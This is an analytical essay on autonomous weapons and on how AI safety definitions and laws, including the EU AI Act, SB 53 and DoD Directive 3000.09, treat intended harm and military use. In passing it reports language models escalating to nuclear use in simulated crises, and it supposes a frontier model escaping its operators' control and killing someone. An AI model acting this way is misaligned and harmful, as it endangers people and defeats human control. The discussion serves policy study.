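Even where the institutions work well, the reply is a stronger reason to limit what safety researchers decide than what they study. Public health researchers count people shot by police, including those shot lawfully, without claiming the right to decide when an officer may fire. AI safety researchers could likewise count the people killed by autonomous weapons and let a parliament decide whether to buy more of the weapons.

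## Whether more reliable weapons leave people safer

Autonomous weapons could kill more people in total even as they made fewer mistakes. Engineers working to the military safety standards would see only the improvement, because their records exclude intended deaths.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an army carries out 1,000 attacks with a munition, and each attack kills at most one person. The munition kills the intended target in 950 attacks, someone else in 20, and nobody in 30. After an upgrade, it kills the intended target in 990 attacks, someone else in 5, and nobody in 5. Accidental deaths fall by three quarters, but total deaths rise from 970 to 995.

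Commanders may also use a more reliable munition more often. If the number of attacks doubles, accidental deaths are still half what they were before the upgrade, but total deaths roughly double.

If the army instead has a fixed list of 950 intended targets and stops once it has killed them, it needs only about 960 attacks with the upgraded munition, so total deaths fall.

| | Attacks | Intended deaths | Accidental deaths | Total deaths |
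|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 1,000 | 950 | 20 | 970 |
| After, same number of attacks | 1,000 | 990 | 5 | 995 |
| After, same number of targets killed | 960 | 950 | 5 | 955 |
| After, twice as many attacks | 2,000 | 1,980 | 10 | 1,990 |

The totals count every death equally. Defenders of lawful force reject this, because they think a soldier taking part in an invasion is a legitimate target and a bystander is not. Suppose an intended death counts for a fraction *w* of an accidental one. With 1,000 attacks, the upgrade changes the harm from 950*w* + 20 to 990*w* + 5, which is an increase only if *w* is more than 0.375. If attacks also double, harm increases whenever *w* is more than about 0.01. Someone who gave an enemy soldier's life a fiftieth of the weight of a civilian's would accept the upgrade alone, but not if it doubled the number of attacks.

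The example also leaves out the people an attack might save. Over 1,000 attacks, the upgrade adds 25 deaths overall. If the 40 extra hits stopped soldiers who would have killed more than 25 people, the upgrade would save lives on balance.

Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on the total harm they cause. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Sparrow thinks the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger than its critics admit. He still objects to such targeting because he thinks armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians for reasons that do not rest on consequences.

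### The case for precision

During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a paper for the UN talks on these weapons, uses the bridge to show that an army with accurate weapons can fire fewer of them. Such an army can also use smaller warheads, and the paper describes a missile then under development that would deliver a 10-pound warhead to within a metre of its target.

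Autonomy could spare civilians in other ways. Software that searches drone video could alert commanders to people they would otherwise overlook. Robots sent ahead of a patrol could draw enemy fire, giving soldiers time to check who else is nearby before shooting back.

The munition looks best when compared with a cruder weapon. If the army would otherwise have used artillery barrages that each killed one bystander, even the original munition would have spared 980 bystanders in 1,000 attacks. A side that destroys its targets quickly might also win sooner, saving people who would have died later in the war.

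These are good reasons to want accurate weapons, but the American paper gives no casualty figures and no evidence that precision shortens wars. In its best example, the bridge, people aimed the weapon, so the example is much stronger evidence for guidance than for letting software choose the target.

A US statement to the *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) called obtaining the humanitarian benefits one of the technology's main challenges. On this view, a government that bans such weapons could be responsible for civilian deaths the weapons would have prevented. The US government's aim is still close to a definition of safety that excludes intended harm. In its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the key issue is making sure machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and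 operators, a standard by which the upgrade from 950 intended deaths to 990 would be a success.

*Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, by the roboticist Arkin, makes the most ambitious case that autonomous weapons could make civilians safer. Soldiers sometimes shoot first because they are afraid, but a robot does not need to protect itself when it is unsure of a target. It could also have better sensors, combine more information, and act without anger. People under stress tend to fit new information to their existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and a robot could avoid this. Robots working beside soldiers could also report war crimes. Arkin concludes that if robots came to obey the law of war better than people do, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

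Arkin qualified this argument. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. In a later article, he recommended such weapons only for limited missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers. There is still too little combat evidence to test his prediction, since autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026).

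Arkin also says peace is always preferable to war, and that his argument applies only once restraint has failed. If robots made that failure more likely, they could obey the law perfectly and still increase deaths. He lists this among the objections to his view and says he has answered it elsewhere.

### Whether war becomes easier to start

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) assumes, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. It warns that a government risks less opposition at home when fewer of its own soldiers die. A strong country could therefore invade a weak one more easily, and evenly matched countries could fight more small conflicts, any of which might spread.

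If Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right, the problem gets worse as the weapons get better, even if civilian casualties fall. Engineers cannot solve it by improving the software, because better software lets an army leave its soldiers at home. The researchers therefore recommend that armies keep a significant human presence on the battlefield. They also expect weaker countries that cannot inflict casualties on an army of machines to turn to terrorism and assassination.

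Some evidence from public opinion suggests that fewer accidents could lead to more attacks. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) reports an experiment in which Americans judged hypothetical military strikes that varied randomly in expected civilian casualties, chance of success and type of weapon. Casualties had the largest effect on support. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative article on the study, argues that states therefore have an incentive to rely more on force that the public sees as precise. In the invented example, the fall from 20 accidental deaths to 5 could itself help cause the doubling of attacks. However, approval of a strike in a survey is only weak evidence about whether a state would start a war.

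Research on drones offers more direct evidence. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports that earlier studies found US presidents, security officials and the American public more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft. People piloted these drones remotely, but the same willingness probably extends to autonomous weapons, because they don't put a pilot at risk either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that studies suggest countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can use autonomous systems instead of troops.

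Cheap weapons can also discourage war. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that traditional assumptions about deterrence no longer hold when a system costing thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one costing millions. Such weapons could tempt a state to launch the mass attack in case 5, but they could equally protect a small country from a neighbour with a large fleet of tanks. Whether they lead to more or fewer wars depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from them, and none of these studies shows which.

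### Whether small clashes spread

Drones may make clashes more common but less likely to escalate. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg tested this difference with wargames. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. In an otherwise identical scenario, the other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom died. All three of these teams recommended retaliatory military strikes, and none of the drone teams did.

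Seven games is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If three teams were going to recommend strikes whatever they had lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put all three in the group that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also reports that survey experiments with military officers supported the finding.

The experiment has limited relevance to the loitering munition. The drone was remotely piloted and unarmed, and the players were reacting to the loss of a machine. A country whose tank crews have just been killed in a mass launch has much more reason to retaliate. The players who showed restraint also had half an hour to talk, and people might not have that long if two autonomous systems were shooting at each other.

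Lin-Greenberg argues in a later book, *The Remote Revolution*, that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. These effects could cancel out. If drones doubled the number of clashes but halved each clash's chance of becoming a large war, the expected number of large wars would stay the same. In an interview with Dizikes (2025) for *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

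The main fear about autonomous weapons is a "flash war", in which machines react to each other faster than people can intervene. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre explains why better engineering might not prevent one. An army wants to predict what its own weapons will do, but when they are fighting other autonomous weapons, the enemy can exploit anything predictable. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons faster and less predictable.

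*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which millions of drones guard borders under fixed rules. One violation triggers an automatic response, which crosses another boundary and triggers the next. This could happen even if every drone followed its instructions. The scenario is not evidence, but escalation has been the main way that wars became large over the past 200 years, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025).

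Most wargame experiments with AI have language models play national leaders rather than control weapons. In one such study, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. But League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game in which the AI players at first avoided war, and concluded that the cause of AI escalation is unknown. Neither result shows how a munition that can only choose between vehicles would affect a crisis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which is closer to that question, judges that autonomous systems in proxy wars are "somewhat likely" to make great-power conflict more probable, but leaves several counterarguments unresolved, including that AI may help governments manage crises.

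Aguirre argues that even a small increase in the danger of nuclear war would outweigh the lives saved by replacing soldiers with machines. Suppose a war would kill *H* soldiers, and using machines instead would save them but change the probability that the war leads to a nuclear war killing *N* people from *p* to *q*. Expected deaths rise if *q* − *p* is greater than *H*/*N*. If 50,000 soldiers would die and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, that threshold is one in 20,000.

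The calculation is correct, but it would favour the machines just as strongly if they lowered the probability by one in 20,000. Nobody can measure a change that small. The estimates Aguirre cites for a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades range from about 0.5% to 20%.

### Killing without an army

Aguirre worries more about weapons that target people than about weapons that attack crewed vehicles. A small drone that recognises and kills people could be used for massacres, and would let one person carry out killings that once took many people. Vehicles are more likely to be valid military targets, and any mass destruction would fall on the enemy's armed forces.

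Aguirre estimates that mass production could lower the price of such a drone to $100. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. The drones might fit in a single shipping container. These figures are projections, and they leave out any defences a city might have.

*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists more demanding conditions for a global catastrophe, including drones that cost less than a dollar each and defences that lag behind. It concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to threaten human survival. An attack that fell far short of that could still be one of the worst massacres in history.

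Better recognition software would make such an attack easier to direct. An army could use the software to avoid children and the wounded, as Aguirre acknowledges, but a militia could use the same software to find and attack members of an ethnic group.

Governments could use reliable weapons against their own people too. Soldiers ordered to fire on protesters sometimes refuse, and a ruler who expects them to refuse may not give the order. A weapon that fires whenever it is commanded to removes this obstacle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that, without careful safeguards, replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons threatens representative government. They add that war crimes are easier to hide when fewer people are on the battlefield.

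Programming the munition to refuse unlawful orders might help, but Aguirre points out that a weapon able to disobey its commander creates a new danger that people will lose control of it. Soldiers also commit atrocities that nobody ordered, as Arkin argues. An obedient machine would prevent those atrocities but make it easier to carry out ordered ones. Which effect is larger depends on the government, and there are no data comparing the two for autonomous weapons.

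### Thresholds and the arms race

Armies may also field AI before it is reliable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the supposed race with China is eroding the safety thresholds that governments apply to other dangerous technology. A threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found risk analysis, who thought technologists should estimate risks and let democratic institutions decide how much was acceptable. The United States developed standards for nuclear systems this way during an actual arms race.

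Governments have not agreed equivalent thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have set their own instead, often using terms from safety engineering in a weaker sense. For example, a safety case must be about a particular use, so general tests of an AI model's abilities cannot support one, just as an aircraft regulator could not certify a "generic" vehicle. They also criticise the Israeli army for using AI to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, although such models are known to perform poorly in Arabic.

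The Safety Integrity Level scale shows how strict engineers can be. Level 1 allows a safety function to fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed, while level 4 allows no more than 0.01%. As a loose comparison, the invented munition's rate of killing the wrong person fell from 2% of attacks, which is level 1, to 0.5% after the upgrade, which is level 2. The 10% error rate reported for Lavender is at the very bottom of the scale.

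Khlaaf and Myers West rely mainly on policy documents and reported incidents. They do not measure whether military systems have become less safe, so their evidence that standards have fallen is stronger than their evidence that accidents have increased.

Their view of intended harm is unclear. They write in one passage that safety concerns failures in pursuing a system's purpose, "and not the intent itself". Later they say that safety includes preventing hazards "due to the system intent itself", which could include harm to the tank crew. But they want military testing to prevent casualties "whilst maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries", within the law. Their proposals mostly support applying the narrow definition more strictly.

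A stricter testing requirement could prevent intended deaths as well as accidents. If the army had to keep its munition in testing until the error rate fell below 1%, it could not carry out the first 1,000 attacks. That would spare the 950 intended targets and the 20 other people, unless the army attacked them with another weapon. After the upgrade, the munition would pass the test, and the requirement would no longer prevent attacks. Aguirre similarly says that early autonomous weapons are dangerous because they are incompetent and later ones because they are competent.

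The unit used for a safety limit matters too. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, whereas a munition's error rate is usually a share of attacks. An army could double its attacks every year and still meet a limit of errors in 1% of attacks. It would eventually exceed a limit on accidental deaths per year, but that limit would still ignore intended deaths.

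*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) also moved towards the narrow approach. It calls for extra oversight of weapons whose AI poses risks such as misidentifying targets or escalating unpredictably, based on technical behaviour, "not system intent". Regulators can test behaviour more easily than a government's readiness for war. But a munition that never made a mistake might escape this oversight, even though the 2024 paper argued that more capable weapons increase the danger of war.

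That danger is the best reason for a wider definition, but most of the evidence for the danger comes from drones with human pilots. To find out whether autonomous weapons pose it too, researchers would need to know how often armies use them and how many people they kill, including the intended targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments publish detailed reports on where they deploy such weapons and what happens when they do.

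## Military exemptions in AI laws and official safety reports

Recent AI laws require some companies to assess risks and report serious incidents, but they mostly exclude military AI. As a result, they will do little to create the public record of autonomous weapons and their victims that Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommended.

These exemptions can be called exemptions by user. They differ from the exclusion of intended harm because they depend on who uses a system and for what purpose, not on whether anyone intended the harm.

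### European law

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, bans some AI systems and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. Article 2(3) exempts systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL 2022) had criticized a draft for not making clear whether the Act would apply to systems that companies developed on their own initiative to sell to armed forces.

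The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the military exemption in Article 2(3). Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds a paragraph 13. Paragraph 3 is unchanged in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Cobalt, another law firm.

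Because the exemption depends on purpose, the Act can cover some uses of a weapon and not others. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Act applies to a military system if someone uses it, even temporarily, for "law enforcement or public security purposes". If police borrowed the loitering munition to attack protesters (case 4), the Act would apply, though it would not necessarily forbid the attack.

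A government might avoid the EU AI Act by calling a protest a threat to national security. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, notes that national security and public security are hard to distinguish in practice. It also describes a conflict between the Act's national security exemption and EU case law, which a future court ruling could resolve by narrowing the exemption.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe (2024) convention excludes defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. A separate clause lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, but only on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.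 The defence clause has no such condition, although international law still binds armies.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 covers companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law as enacted, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

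- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition then excludes risks from "Lawful activity of the federal government".

This exemption makes little difference to the tank crew (case 1), because lawful killing in war is not murder, a tank crew is much smaller than 50 people, and the munition's software is probably not a frontier model. The exemption matters more if a government laboratory uses a frontier model to help design nuclear weapons, or a federal agency lets such a model conduct cyberattacks without supervision.

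The exemption covers only lawful activity by the US federal government, not an allied army's use of the same model. SB 53 also requires developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, regardless of whether the incident meets the definition of catastrophic risk. Read literally, this means that if a frontier model in a military system escaped its operators' control and killed someone, the developer would have to inform California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between the developer and a federal body, so the Pentagon could probably write a contract that prevented the report.

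New York and Illinois have adopted the same exemption. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, lists lawful federal activity among the exclusions and says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly used California's wording in its bill. Large developers must start publishing their plans in Illinois in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California, New York and Illinois were the three states with frontier AI laws when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) came out in October.

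Congress, unlike the states, can regulate the Pentagon's use of AI. In August 2026 a House Democrat was pressing for a committee vote on a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with new language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. It was still a discussion draft in December, when California legislators introduced more AI bills (Newsweek, 2026, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*). If Congress passed the draft as written, the law could displace even the limited duties in SB 53.

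### International reports and definitions

In August 2025 the UN set up a scientific panel to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, along with an annual Global Dialogue on how to govern it. The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) states that the activities of both are "limited to the non-military domain".

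This limit became stricter during the negotiations. In a June draft from the United Nations, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the panel. The next draft added that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of military AI. By 17 July, another draft had extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do, and the General Assembly kept that wording.

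According to Minkara, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for terms ending in February 2029. The United Nations confirms on its website that they will examine only non-military AI. They could presumably still study how often image-recognition software fails on unfamiliar pictures, which would help anyone testing the munition, but not how an army uses such software to choose targets.

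The International AI Safety Report 2026 limits its scope by technology. It covers only general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, so single-purpose software in a munition is outside its scope whoever owns the weapon. A general-purpose model that helped an army plan strikes would be the right type of technology, but the harm would also have to fit one of the report's three risk groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. If the model mistook a school for a barracks, the error would count as a malfunction, but deaths from the lawful bombing of a correctly identified barracks would not clearly fit any group.

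The OECD defines an AI incident more broadly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury. Read literally, this covers the tank crew's deaths, because it includes use as well as malfunction and applies regardless of who uses the system or what anyone intends. The AI Act is less clear. It defines a "serious incident" as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to a death or another serious harm, which suggests that a system can cause an incident without malfunctioning, but the definition does not specify how.

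### The reasons for leaving out military AI

The most common reason for military exemptions is that the body making the rules has limited legal power over military matters. Recital 24 of the AI Act relies on the EU treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The European Commission (2025) traces the Council of Europe's defence clause to the Council's 1949 Statute. SB 53 does not explain its exemption, which a California State Assembly analysis lists among several added by amendment. The exemption is probably there because American states have very little power to regulate the federal government.

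Lack of legal competence is a good reason for the EU not to regulate armies, but it does not prevent national parliaments from doing so. It is a poor reason to limit a scientific panel, which does not regulate anyone. The General Assembly asked the UN panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the UN already hosts talks on autonomous weapons. The resolution gives no reason for limiting the panel. Some governments may have refused to support the panel without the limit, which would fit the changes between drafts.

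Recital 24 also justifies the exemption by calling public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used with lethal force. This is reasonable for the strike on the tank, but the exemption is much wider than this reason supports. It also covers software that an army uses to predict when its trucks need new brakes, and the law of war offers little guidance on truck maintenance.

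None of the exemptions mentions secrecy, though it seems an obvious motive. Recital 24 comes closest, referring to the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work. Legislators can protect secrets without a complete exemption. SB 53, for example, lets developers redact published documents to protect national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as national security permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

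The International AI Safety Report leaves out the munition because it focuses on general-purpose models. SB 53 has the same focus and would probably leave the munition out even without its exemption. This focus also excludes systems that aren't weapons, such as a narrow medical program that recommends the wrong dose.

None of these reasons depends on intended harm falling outside safety, and the same laws cover a good deal of intended harm by civilians. The AI Act bans certain manipulative systems whether distorting people's behaviour is their objective or only their effect. The 2026 amendments added a ban on systems for making realistic sexual images of people without their consent, which harm people when they work as intended. In SB 53, the California legislature said its concern about catastrophic risks covered both "malicious uses and malfunctions".

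The AI Act comes closest to excluding intended harm from safety in Recital 27, which summarises non-binding ethics guidelines from 2019 that describe technical robustness and safety partly as minimising "unintended harm". But the Act itself defines risk only by the probability and severity of harm, without reference to intent. Military exemptions are therefore weak evidence that legislators think of safety as covering only accidents.

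### Accidents that the exemptions leave out

Everyone agrees that the strike on the ambulance (case 2) is a safety failure, but the AI Act does not apply to it because the army was using the munition for a military purpose. The Act's exemption for military use is in this respect wider than an exclusion of intended harm, because it also covers harm that the army did not intend. The table compares the Act with an exclusion based on the narrow reading of "intended", which covers only harm that the commander or government aimed at.

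| Case | Exclusion of intended harm | Military exemption in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tank crew (1) | Left out | Left out |
| Ambulance (2) | Covered | Left out |
| Bystanders (3) | Covered | Left out |
| Protesters (4), on government orders | Left out | Covered, unless the purpose is national security |
| Mass launch (5) | Extra deaths covered, unless the government wanted the war | Left out |

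The two rules always lead to the same result for the tank crew. They also do so for the protesters if the purpose was national security, and for the mass launch if the government wanted the war. They lead to opposite results for the ambulance and the bystanders. A researcher who defends the exclusion so that engineers can concentrate on accidents should therefore object to the AI Act's exemption. If a European army bombed a school because its data were out of date, as US forces reportedly did in Minab, the Act would not require anyone to report it as a serious incident.

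### One model in civilian and military use

If a large Californian company trained a frontier model that can interpret images and released it in the United States and Europe, SB 53 would require the company to publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. In Europe, the company would have to follow the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

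A European firm then uses the model to build a tool that searches drone footage for vehicles trapped by floods, which makes the firm the provider of an AI system. If the tool counts as high-risk, then once the deadlines that the EU postponed in 2026 have passed, the firm will have to test it, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

An army then buys the tool and uses it, unchanged, to find tanks for its munitions to attack. Recital 24 places this use outside the Act, so the army has no duties under the Act for it. The firm still has duties towards its civilian customers. The Californian company's duties probably continue too, because Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems" and does not mention the general-purpose models they are built on. The exemption for scientific research, by contrast, refers to "AI systems or AI models".

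If the tool labels an ambulance as a tank and a munition destroys it, the Act does not require the army to tell the firm or a regulator. Rescue workers may be using the same software, and the same error could lead them to overlook an ambulance stuck in a flood. If someone died as a result of that rescue error and the tool is high-risk, the firm would have to report it. The military exemption can therefore make civilians less safe, because the firm may not get an earlier warning that would have let it correct the fault.

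If the firm made a separate version only for armies, the Act would not apply to that version. If it sold one version to both armies and police forces, it would have to comply with the Act, though armies could still use the tool freely. If an army lent its military-only version to the police for crowd control, the police would have to make sure that it complied.

The US military might also buy access to the original model. The company would still have to publish its general risk assessments, but these assessments would not have to cover risks from lawful federal activity. The company would also have to report a loss of control that killed someone, if the military told the company about it and the contract did not prevent a report.

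### Whether other rules fill the gap

These exemptions can be criticized for leaving military AI without a common framework for managing risk. In a SecurityWeek article, Francesca Fanucci of ECNL criticizes the wording of the Council of Europe's convention, calling its obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that the treaty may be hard to enforce. According to the article, a government can describe almost anything as national security in a tense period.

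Neither of the two European texts covers what the other omits. The EU plans to implement the convention mainly through the AI Act, which has its own national security exemption, as EU Monitor notes.

Defenders of the exemptions reply that military AI is already subject to the law of war and to defence ministries' own safety and weapons rules. This is largely true. The American and British safety standards both require engineers to record and reduce the danger to the ambulance, and in some ways they are stricter than general AI laws. SB 53, for example, sets no limit on how often a model may make a mistake.

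The reply works better for unlawful attacks than for accidents. The law of war applies to every army, but it does not define an AI incident or require armies to tell other users when software fails. Safety standards cover these matters only within the country or organisation that adopts them. If two allied armies bought the same targeting software and one discovered that it mistakes ambulances for tanks, that army might not have to warn the other.

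Governments could fix this without regulating intended killing. They could agree to share reports of mistaken strikes with other users of the software, and leave out lawful strikes on enemy soldiers. The UN panel could help develop a common method for these reports if the General Assembly widened the panel's mandate. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027.

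## How the rules on autonomous weapons treat failure and intended use

Armed forces have their own rules for the weapons that AI laws exclude. Some are meant to prevent failure, by ensuring that an autonomous weapon does what its commander intends, while others limit what the commander may use it for. A definition of AI safety that excludes intended harm covers roughly the same problems as the rules on failure. The United States has written detailed rules on failure but opposes new binding limits on what autonomous weapons may do.

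### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. One of its stated purposes is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that "could lead to unintended engagements". An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

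Under the directive, a weapon fails if it loses some of its intended functionality or cannot perform as its designers or users intended. The cause can be a coding error, an operator's mistake, jamming, a decoy or an unexpected situation on the battlefield. Deliberate interference by an enemy hacker therefore counts as a cause of failure, but destroying an intended target does not count as a failure. The definition adds that minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

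The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, but it does not require a person to approve each target. For the loitering munition, choosing the search area and the target description might meet this requirement.

The munition would still face the strictest procedure. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if the operator has selected an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as a specific group. The munition's operator describes a type of vehicle and the software chooses which ones to attack, so senior officials would normally have to approve the munition twice.

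The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the munition before formal development. They check that it will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intend, and that it will break off or request instructions if it cannot. They also check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", that engineers plan realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat the munition, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

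Before the munition enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official as one of the three reviewers, who now look for results instead of plans. Tests must have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also monitor changes in its surroundings or use that could cause failures.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that protect ships and bases by shooting down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it for urgent military need. An approved weapon has to go through both stages again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

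Most of these checks concern failure. The legal reviews are the main exception, because a weapon that works perfectly can still be unlawful. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that experts found the directive's new flowchart and working group helpful, and that the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons. These assessments are compatible, because the Department of Defense clarified how a weapon gets approved but did not declare any category of autonomous weapon unacceptable.

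### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. After the update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year to keep pace with AI, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS.

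The update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). This rule addresses failure but not intended use, because a weapon that always respected the chain of command would still carry out an order to attack protesters.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter what would limit the dangers if a revision shortened testing, sped up fielding or left commanders less able to exercise judgment. He described these as risks to American service members, allies and partners. His concern is reasonable, since a hurried test might miss the software's difficulty with ambulances, but it is mainly about weapons that do not work properly.

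The definitions are also in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them. CSIS would go further and treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of sensors, software and weapons that leads to an attack, as a weapon system. Programs that only suggest targets might then need the same scrutiny as the munition. Congress may also add requirements, since a Senate panel has approved rules on the subject (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

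### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States has promoted similar standards abroad. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding.

States that endorse the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy agree to give each military AI system a well-defined use, test it rigorously, train its operators, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, including weapons. They should also be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These commitments cover all military AI, so they apply to a targeting database as well as to a munition.

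The declaration mostly relies on existing law to govern intended use, and it calls for legal reviews to help states follow that law. The February version also said that states should keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out. An army could keep every commitment in the final text and still use the munition to kill any number of tank crews.

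### Distinction, proportionality and legal review

The rules that limit an army's choice of targets come mainly from international humanitarian law. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack enemy fighters and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects. The tank crew is a lawful target, except for any member who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule sets no fixed ratio between the two, and what counts as excessive depends on circumstances that can change while a munition is circling. Attackers must also do what is feasible to verify their targets, and must call off an attack if they learn that the target is not military. A commander with no way to contact the munition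 after launch could not call off the attack.

These rules are about intended use, but a weapon's reliability affects how they apply. Attacking an ambulance because of an honest and reasonable mistake is not normally a war crime. But if an army knows that the munition's software often confuses ambulances with tanks, and launches it over a road where both are common, the attack may be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. A lawyer deciding whether the army may use the weapon at all therefore needs the same test results that an engineer uses to reduce failures.

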